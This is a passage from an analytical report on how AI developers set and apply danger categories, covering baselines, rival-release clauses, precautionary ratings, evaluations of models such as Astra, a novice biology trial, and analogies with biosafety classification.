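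### Five small steps

A similar problem arises when models are released one after another. In an invented example, attackers with only 2021 tools succeed 1% of the time, and each of five successive models adds one percentage point to the success rate. A model enters the danger category if it adds more than two points to the baseline.

| Model | Attackers' chance of success | Gain over the previous model | Over the line? | Gain over 2021 tools | Over the line? |
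|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2% | 1 point | No | 1 point | No |
| **Second** | 3% | 1 point | No | 2 points | No |
| **Third** | 4% | 1 point | No | 3 points | Yes |
| **Fourth** | 5% | 1 point | No | 4 points | Yes |
| **Fifth** | 6% | 1 point | No | 5 points | Yes |

If assessors compare each model with the one before, the baseline rises with the models and none enters the category, even though attackers end up succeeding six times as often. If assessors use the fixed baseline, the third model and its successors enter the category.

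The moving baseline also makes the result depend on the release schedule. A company that released only the fifth model would add five points at once and be well over the threshold. If it released all five in turn, it could release that same model without ever triggering its own safeguards. This could happen unintentionally, since frequent small releases are now normal for commercial reasons. The five models could also come from five different companies, each comparing its model with the best one already on sale.

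### When an old baseline restricts too much

A fixed baseline fails in the opposite way. Suppose someone publishes the weights of a model as capable as the fifth one, and another company then finishes a hosted model that also takes attackers to 6%. Compared with 2021 tools, the hosted model adds five percentage points, so a fixed baseline puts it in the category even though attackers can already reach 6% with the published model.

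If 100 people a year attempted attacks and had no alternative, refusing to help them would prevent about five successful attacks. But if 90 of them switched to the free model, and the other ten couldn't get it running and fell back on the tools of 2021, refusing all 100 would prevent only about half a successful attack a year (ten attempts, each five percentage points less likely to succeed). The refusals would still block just as many security researchers and hospital technicians. The category would still correctly describe what the model can do, but it would no longer indicate how much good the restrictions do.

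Free alternatives can arrive quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both figures are averages over particular tests, so the gap in a specific dangerous ability could be longer or shorter. Tests that allow little computing will also understate the gap if the newest models gain most from long runs, as the Institute found in its earlier cyber tests.

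A company can reduce both problems by measuring a model against two baselines. The model's gain over what was available on a fixed date would decide its category, so that small increases add up. Its gain over what attackers can already get would help decide which safeguards are still worthwhile. A rival model should count towards the second baseline only to the extent that attackers would use it. In the example, ten people could not use it, and the company would need evidence for that number.

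### What the developers' clauses allow

OpenAI comes close to this arrangement for biological and chemical weapons, where it compares models with the tools of 2021. Separately, section 4.3 of its framework allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

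OpenAI's clause relaxes safeguards but leaves the model in its category. When OpenAI introduced it, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could contribute to such a release, but a rival's launch alone doesn't permit one.

The conditions can be weaker than they sound. If the rival has published its weights with no effective protection, almost any filter on OpenAI's model would be more protective. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether overall risk would "meaningfully" increase, and that test is open to the five-model problem. Each relaxation might add too little risk to be meaningful when compared with the level of risk after the previous one.

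Under another part of OpenAI's framework, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. That part doesn't require a public statement, so a rival's release could make existing safeguards seem sufficient without OpenAI formally using the clause that does.

Anthropic's policy on rivals has changed more. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely soon. The second version required only that another developer would pass, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised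 that it would then also press the US government to act.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's pause commitment. It also changed how the company sets protections for future models. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker protections and promises stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Its existing protections stayed in place.

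An appendix to the current policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. "Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Commitment | Will Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one** | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
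| **All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make that argument** | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| **A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table doesn't cover the case that worries people most, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to pausing. The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, so neither would apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not automate research.

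If Anthropic relies on marginal risk while it considers the industry's total risk high, it must compare its models and protections with its competitors', show how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals have already created. As at OpenAI, a rival's actions can change how the company responds to a danger without changing how it describes that danger.

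### A race to the bottom?

Critics of such clauses fear that companies will use each other's lax safeguards to justify weakening their own. If one developer releases a model with poor safeguards, a second could relax its own to just above that level, and a third could point to both. Each could claim to have added little risk. The least careful company would then set the standard for the rest, even if the others would have preferred a higher one.

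OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that accepts this overhead while its competitors don't has an incentive to conclude that its safeguards make little difference.

Anthropic replies that restraint by one company can make matters worse if careless companies take the lead. This is plausible, but no such situation had arisen when Anthropic wrote its policy. The size of the safety loss is also uncertain, and the company estimating it is the one that would have to stop. Later events are some evidence that competition leaves room for restraint. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it accepted that the new requirements slow its releases.

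Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's change as more honest. If the company had kept its pledge to pause and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an open admission that some protections depend on what others do. But the new policy creates the same incentive, since Anthropic can still go ahead by arguing that the added risk is small. The disclosures and extra approvals make a bad argument easier to catch, but Anthropic still writes the argument, and its executives and board belong to the company that benefits.

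The clauses also require knowledge that developers may not have. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't know enough to tell which of its three situations applies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes companies making safety decisions without knowing their rivals' standards, and proposes shared standards as a starting point. If companies could verify that their rivals met such standards, they would need escape clauses much less. Without verification, a company can easily end up applying a clause on the basis of rumours about a rival.

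The race-to-the-bottom objection is therefore persuasive against clauses that let a company lower its protections based on its own assessment of a rival. It is weak against Anthropic's promise to match better protections, because that promise can only raise the standard. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy the promise.

### Using the time before others catch up

If open models are only months behind, a developer that restricts its own model mostly delays the danger. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and who has them will become harder as more developers can build them. It says society should therefore also reduce the harm from a given level of AI by discouraging harmful use, defending against attacks, or limiting the damage afterwards. In the hospital example, police could pursue the criminals, technicians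 could repair vulnerable systems, and hospitals could keep backups that let them treat patients during an attack.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025) calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". On this view, a danger category serves partly as a warning. Defenders learn what is coming while only a few companies have the capability, and the restrictions give them time to prepare.

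OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026. If open models reached its cyber abilities four to seven months later, defenders would have until between January and April 2027 to prepare. Two days after the rating, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. The skills that make a model dangerous also help with this work. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, expands Daybreak initiative with 2 new tiers*, approved defenders can use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, review code and check that repairs work.

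Whether a few months is enough depends on the danger. A software company may be able to fix a flaw within days, but a hospital may run equipment that nobody has updated for years. Preparing for a new pathogen could take longer still, and OpenAI's framework notes that society has few safeguards against one. If defenders need a year and rivals need four months, the first developer's restrictions leave eight months uncovered, however strict they are. To close that gap, other developers would have to hold back too, or defenders would have to work faster. A thief who published the first developer's weights would end the four-month delay immediately.

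Adaptation can also give a developer a reason to do less. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, saying that it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed societal solutions. The second is a weak reason to stop tracking a danger, since pandemics also need a societal response and OpenAI still tracks biology.

### Should better defences lower a category?

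Defences can clearly affect which safeguards a model needs. It is less clear that they should move the model to a lower category, although OpenAI's undated wording for Critical would allow it.

Average protection can mislead when attackers can choose their targets. Suppose 80% of hospitals fix the flaws that the model exploits, which brings attackers' success rate there back to 1%, while the other 20% do nothing and the rate there stays at 3%. If attackers choose hospitals at random, they succeed 1.4% of the time, so the model adds 0.4 percentage points, which is below the developer's half-point line. But if attackers can find the unprotected hospitals and attack only those, they still succeed 3% of the time and the model still adds two points. The category should change only if the defences hold against attackers who look for the weakest target.

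A low rate of successful attacks may be partly due to restrictions on access to the model. If OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber work to vetted testers, saw few attacks and concluded that defences had improved, it might lower the category and open up access, and the attacks could then begin. Testers would have to try the unrestricted model against current defences in a controlled setting to separate the effect of the restrictions from that of better defences.

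For most purposes, keeping the category and relaxing the safeguards would be better. A developer could define its cyber category by a dated set of target systems, just as it can define a biological one by the tools of a given year. Astra would stay Critical because it could break into many systems that were well protected in 2026. If the same systems were much harder to attack in 2028, the company could publish that finding and widen access. People could still compare Astra with a later model, because the label would mean the same thing for both.

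A threshold based on expected harm is different, because better defences reduce expected harm. Even then, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the lower rating, usually the developer. An independent body would need evidence from hospitals and governments as well as from the developer, and it should ask for more before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can undo their release.

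## How is a model classified when the evidence is unclear?

Often neither a developer nor its critics can prove which danger category a model belongs in. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards, so it needs a way to handle cases where its tests are inconclusive.

### From test scores to a verdict

Under its framework, OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, staff choose in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. They can follow up with "deep dives", such as probing by experts, evaluations by outside testers and laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score doesn't automatically settle a model's category. The group either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold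 or asks for a deep dive. Company leaders accept or reject its recommendations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives the results of four biology tests on laboratory problems that a novice would struggle to solve. OpenAI based the indicative scores on how well human experts did.

| Test | Indicative score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
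|---|---|---|---|
| **Virology problems** | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| **Errors in published procedures** | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| **Hands-on knowledge** | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| **Errors in unpublished procedures** | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution because the test results were unclear. Astra declined to answer fully on more than a quarter of the hands-on knowledge questions, and OpenAI counted all of those as correct so as not to underestimate the model. The true score could be anywhere between 63% and 90%, a range that includes the indicative score. OpenAI also suspects that two of the four tests have become too easy to tell recent models apart. It said laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

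### Above, below or neither

To show that a model is above a danger threshold, testers need to see it do what the threshold describes, or something very close to it. To show that it is below the threshold, they can look for a skill that the harm requires and that the model lacks even with generous help. If the model has that skill, the result is inconclusive, because the harm may also require other skills that the model lacks.

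In cybersecurity, OpenAI saw Astra break into well-protected software and concluded that it was over the Critical line. In AI self-improvement, Astra solved 78% of a set of real research bugs, which was below the indicative score, and OpenAI concluded that it was under the High line. In biology, the tests could not show whether Astra was over or under the High line.

A finding that a model is below a danger threshold is usually the least certain, because test scores are only lower bounds on what the model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by requiring stricter safeguards both when a model reached a threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. OpenAI's rules for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold don't require this caution in unclear cases, but the company has often acted as though they did.

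### Three precautionary ratings

Anthropic used its rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard without having determined that the model needed it. ASL-3 was meant to stop people with fairly modest resources from getting help with weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the weights. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need this protection. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing the safeguards anyway because it expected a later model might. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4, but under the lower ASL-2 standard.

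The ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 included filters that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material and added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs. The company said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI gave a High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model past it. This reasoning avoids the mistake in the five-model example, where assessors compared each model only with the one before.

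The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But it failed all 15 virology questions that SecureBio chose because o3 usually got them wrong. Seven outside experts thought the model could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

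Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not be sure of the danger. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies require.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past cyberattacks that did severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do it at scale. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and it judged earlier models below High because they had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI called passing them "necessary but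 not sufficient" for a High rating, partly because the tests lacked the active defences and clutter of a real network, but it could no longer rule out High.

The difference from the previous model was small. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High standard on consistency. On the consistency benchmark, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%, a gap of about one challenge out of the 34 that OpenAI ran. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found the two models "materially similar" overall. GPT-5.3-Codex did well on short tasks but did not complete any of Irregular's longer attack scenarios. (Irregular used different scaffolds for the two models, so the comparison isn't exact.)

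OpenAI may have been right to be cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex, but these results raise the question of whether it should have been equally cautious about GPT-5.2-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company redirected suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. If Irregular was right that GPT-5.2 was about as capable, this safeguard would have achieved little by itself.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

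On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that development would slow until OpenAI had the right safeguards.

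Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that this assessment was preliminary and that Astra did not yet have a Critical rating. OpenAI had treated similar uncertainty differently in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that rating out. A Critical rating would have been more disruptive, because OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't give this as its reason, but it would explain why the company tightened security before settling the category.

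OpenAI then had to find out whether Astra's high scores reflected real ability. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs programs, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But the flaws were old enough that Astra might have learned about them in training, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, then remembered a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. Such knowledge might help an attacker, but it is poor evidence for placing Astra in a category that concerns finding unknown flaws and devising new attacks.

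OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that the tested version lacked some of the official release's defences. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours. On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

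The evidence from outside the company was less clear. OpenAI reports that Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

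Irregular's failures don't cancel OpenAI's successes, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. But it is debatable whether OpenAI's results amount to unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. The tests with a browser and an operating system better fit OpenAI's alternative criterion for Critical, since Astra received only a goal and some standard tools and worked out the attack itself. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which of the two criteria Astra met. Still, the company had seen Astra do something close to what the definition describes, and none of the precautionary ratings were based on such an observation.

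### A laboratory trial with novices

Evidence of this kind is much harder to get in biology, since nobody can ethically ask a novice to make a weapon. The best substitute so far is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders and advised on the design, but did not control it.

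The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments, and had to work out which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
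|---|---|---|
| **Completed all three core tasks** | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| **Completed the cell-growing task** | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. We can learn little from the first row because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the completion rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

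In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, although the estimated probability that it helped at least a little was about 86%. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

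The trial is relevant to the precautionary ratings because participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 from August 2025. OpenAI had treated both ChatGPT agent and the thinking version of GPT-5 as High in biology. The results give little support to the idea that these models could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but they don't show that the models were below the thresholds for those ratings. For the core tasks, the statistical model's best estimate was a 1.32-fold increase, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 9%. The top of its range, 2.35-fold, would raise it to nearly 16%. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether either increase would be "meaningful".

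The trial also differed from the situation that OpenAI's threshold describes. The control group had the internet of 2025, not the tools of 2021. Nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project, so the trial couldn't measure a model's help with those tasks. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and more skilled users might have benefited more from it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and it doesn't show how much Astra, released a year later, would help.

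### When is precaution worth the cost?

A developer that cannot settle the question can still compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. In this invented example, restricting a model that is really below the line costs 1 unit, mostly in lost benefits to honest users. Failing to restrict a model that is really above it costs 50 units. If *p* is the probability that the model is above the line, the expected costs are:

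**cost of leaving it unrestricted = 50 × *p***

**cost of restricting it = 1 × (1 − *p*)**

Restricting the model has a lower expected loss than leaving it unrestricted when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the probability of danger is 10%, the expected loss is 5 units from leaving the model unrestricted and 0.9 from restricting it, so the developer should restrict the model even though it is probably harmless.

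The cutoff above which precaution is worthwhile depends on the potential losses and on how well the safeguards work. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the cutoff is about 4%. If the precaution is to halt development, and a needless halt means a loss of 10 units instead of 1, the cutoff is about 17%. This supports requiring more evidence for a halt than for adding a filter, unless the danger is correspondingly greater. The danger may well be that much greater for a Critical model, since OpenAI reserves that category for new kinds of threat.

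Nobody knows how much worse it is to underrate a model's danger than to overrate it, and a company that wants to release a model could choose a low estimate. But the rule at least makes the company's assumptions visible. It also explains why a developer who believes a model is probably below a danger threshold might still sensibly treat it as above.

### Changing the verdict without moving the line

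New evidence changes the probability that a model exceeds a danger threshold, but the threshold can stay the same. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's odds of success, and before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model does this. The model then passes quick tests that 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones would pass. A dangerous model is three times as likely to pass as a harmless one, so the odds that this model is dangerous rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%.

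Next, the developer runs a laboratory trial that finds no significant effect. The table shows how much this should reassure the developer, depending on how likely the trial was to detect a real doubling. The figures are based on an assumed false alarm rate of 5% for harmless models.

| Chance that the trial would detect a real doubling | Probability of danger after it finds nothing | Is precaution still worthwhile, with a 2% cutoff? |
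|---|---|---|
| **36%, as in the novice trial** | 18% | Yes |
| **90%** | 3.4% | Yes |
| **99%** | 0.3% | No |

A trial as weak as the real one should hardly change the developer's mind. To justify lifting the safeguards in this example, a trial would need to detect a dangerous model about 94% of the time, which is more than the 90% that Hong and colleagues had aimed for. Precautionary ratings can therefore last a long time without anyone acting in bad faith.

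The developer could also reach a lower probability by redefining the threshold as a tripling of the odds. Fewer models would then count as dangerous, but nobody would have learned anything about this one. A reader who sees a model drop from High to a lower rating needs to know whether the evidence or the definition changed. OpenAI used the same definition of Critical for Astra on 7 August and 1 September, so its verdict changed because of the evidence.

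Replacing a test falls between the two, because the official definition stays the same while the score that stands in for it changes. For Astra, OpenAI was retiring two of its three tests for Critical biology and introducing three new ones. It set the new indicative scores partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and admitted that the scores were difficult to choose. Astra scored below the indicative level on both the old and new tests, so the switch didn't decide its rating. If it had reached that level on the old tests but not the new ones, outsiders would have had good reason to ask whether OpenAI had in effect changed the threshold.

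### Does precaution blur the category?

In Anthropic's experience, unclear cases are common. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its preset capability levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies ended.

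Precaution allowed Anthropic to protect its own models during this period. It did less to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed a threshold, which was another of the policy's aims. A company that can't rule out a danger has a weaker case for regulating its rivals than one that can demonstrate it.

Some observers also find precautionary ratings confusing. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same, so the difference hardly matters to a user, but it does matter to anyone who reads the category as a finding about the model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a High rating in biology when it thought the model might have only just crossed the threshold, and gave Astra the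 same rating more than a year later. It also treated the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If nearly every new model gets the same precautionary rating, the rating can't show whether the danger is growing.

Once a company has paid for safeguards, it has little commercial reason to fund an expensive study that might prove they are necessary. It might prefer a study that would allow it to remove them. Outsiders can't easily challenge a precautionary rating, because the company never claimed to have proof that the model is dangerous.

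These reasons justify labeling precautionary ratings clearly, but not waiting for certainty. If Anthropic had waited for proof before protecting Opus 4, it would have released the model without those protections and still lacked a clear answer nine months later. A developer could publish which category's safeguards it is applying to each model, and whether it has shown that the model meets the category's threshold or has merely failed to rule that out. OpenAI's reports already contain this information, but the label "High" omits it.

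A developer could also set a date by which it will review a provisional rating. Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 provisional but gave no review date. Deadlines would be easier to meet in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI took 25 days to settle Astra's cybersecurity rating, while Hong and colleagues published their biology results six months after the last laboratory session.

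## What do hazard categories in other fields show?

Governments and scientists categorized hazards long before AI companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous microbes. The histories of those biosafety levels, a US list of dangerous pathogens and export limits on computers show how well fixed categories keep working when circumstances change.

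### Pathogens and procedures

Biologists classify a pathogen separately from the laboratory that handles it. A pathogen's risk group reflects how badly it harms people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. Group 1 microbes are unlikely to cause disease, while Group 4 pathogens spread readily, and they usually cause serious disease and have no effective treatment. A biosafety level describes the laboratory's design, equipment and working practices. Anthropic brought its term "ASL" closer to "biosafety level" when it restricted the term to safeguards.

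The risk from working with a pathogen depends partly on what people do with it and how competent they are. A vial of blood containing Ebola virus, for example, poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood. For years, many people assumed that a Group 3 pathogen always belonged in a level 3 laboratory. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) calls this a misconception and says that earlier editions encouraged it.

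The fourth edition therefore asks laboratories to assess each piece of work. Staff estimate how likely an exposure is and how bad the consequences would be, and then choose among three sets of precautions. Core requirements apply to all work, heightened measures are for riskier work, and a few laboratories in the world need maximum containment. WHO illustrates this with a microbe that spreads through the air, can infect people in small doses and responds to treatment:

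| Procedure | Likelihood of exposure | Consequences | Initial risk | Precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Genetic test on a sample in which the microbe has been inactivated** | Unlikely | Negligible | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| **Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air** | Possible | Severe | High | Core requirements, safety cabinet and respirators | Medium |

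If the microbe alone determined the laboratory, the technician who tests the inactivated sample would need the same one as the colleague who grows ten litres of the live microbe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, people carried out rapid tests outside laboratories, while scientists who isolated the live virus took heightened precautions (WHO, 2021).

Within national rules, each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. It normally reviews its risk assessment once a year, and sooner after an accident or a change in staff, equipment, procedures or technology. WHO's main argument for this flexibility is that laboratories with little money can spend it where it reduces risk most.

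The drawback is that safety now depends on the quality of each assessment. WHO's own manual lists inadequate or ignored risk assessments among the causes of past exposures. It also warns laboratories not to accept more risk instead of paying for precautions. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they judge whether their own safeguards are good enough.

The fourth edition of WHO's Laboratory Biosafety Manual dropped the automatic match between risk groups and biosafety levels, but it still describes risk groups as one of three common ways for governments to regulate work with pathogens. The others are to regulate particular activities and to list particular pathogens. UAB's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), from the university's biosafety office, therefore overstates the change when it reports that the new edition "discards"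 risk groups and biosafety levels. WHO adds that governments should update their classifications and not copy another country's, because a pathogen that is common in one place may be more dangerous where few people are immune.

### Why AI differs from laboratory work

Assessing each procedure works best when the assessor also controls it. A laboratory director can forbid staff to grow ten litres of a microbe and check that they obey. An AI company can do something similar with its own staff, but a customer can describe one use and pursue another. WHO's approach is therefore a better guide to using a model inside a company than to releasing it publicly.

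A better scaffold can also let a model do more without any change to its weights. Better software does not give a pathogen new abilities, so a laboratory can rely on a description of a pathogen for longer than a developer can rely on a description of a model.

*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the makers of biosafety levels could list specific pathogens. Anthropic, by contrast, had to write its higher levels for models that nobody had built. Anthropic itself stressed how unusual this is, comparing AI to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously develop a rocket boost.

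This is a good objection to treating an AI category as if it were as well understood as a risk group. It is weaker against the if-then structure that Anthropic took from biosafety, because a developer can say what it will do if a model shows a certain ability without knowing which model that will be. Biologists also deal with unknowns. WHO tells them to treat all samples from an unexplained outbreak as potentially infectious, much as an AI developer may treat a model as dangerous when tests can't settle the question.

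### A fixed list with a review date

The US government also keeps lists of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health or agriculture. Anyone who wants to work with them must register. A 2002 law requires the health and agriculture departments to review and republish their lists at least every two years.

The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the final rule from the latest review, lists the law's criteria for human health. Officials must consider the effect of exposure, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, whether treatments and vaccines work, and anything else the health secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) divided these criteria into 15 factors, such as how easily someone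 could produce the agent and how stable it is in the air. A committee of government experts advises, and the public can comment before the departments decide.

In that review, the departments removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from animals. CDC's earlier proposal, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), gives the reasons. The infection usually causes a mild, flu-like illness, kills only 1–2% of untreated patients, responds to antibiotics and rarely passes from person to person. Researchers had also complained that the rules were holding back work on vaccines and tests.

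One of the three species was among the first biological weapons the United States developed, in the 1950s. CDC noted that scientists have since identified many pathogens that are more potent. That alone would be a poor reason to remove *Brucella*, since discovering a worse pathogen doesn't make the bacteria any safer. But CDC's other reasons concern the harm *Brucella* itself can do.

*Brucella* is no longer on the list of likely weapons. Some people objected to the removal because the bacteria infect laboratory staff easily. CDC agreed that a small dose can cause infection but thought the low death rate and available treatment mattered more. In *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), the agriculture department's animal and plant health service (APHIS) still recommends that laboratories handle *Brucella* at biosafety level 3, a separate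 category that calls for strict precautions against accidents.

APHIS applied the same distinction to African horse sickness, a deadly disease of horses. One commenter wanted the virus to stay on the list because no vaccine was available in the United States. APHIS replied that the law is about likely use in bioterrorism as well as deadliness. The virus is hard to use as a weapon because it needs insects to spread it, and vaccines exist abroad. The list is fixed in that an agent is either on it or not, but officials considered attackers and defences when deciding what belonged on it.

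### Slow removals and unknown pathogens

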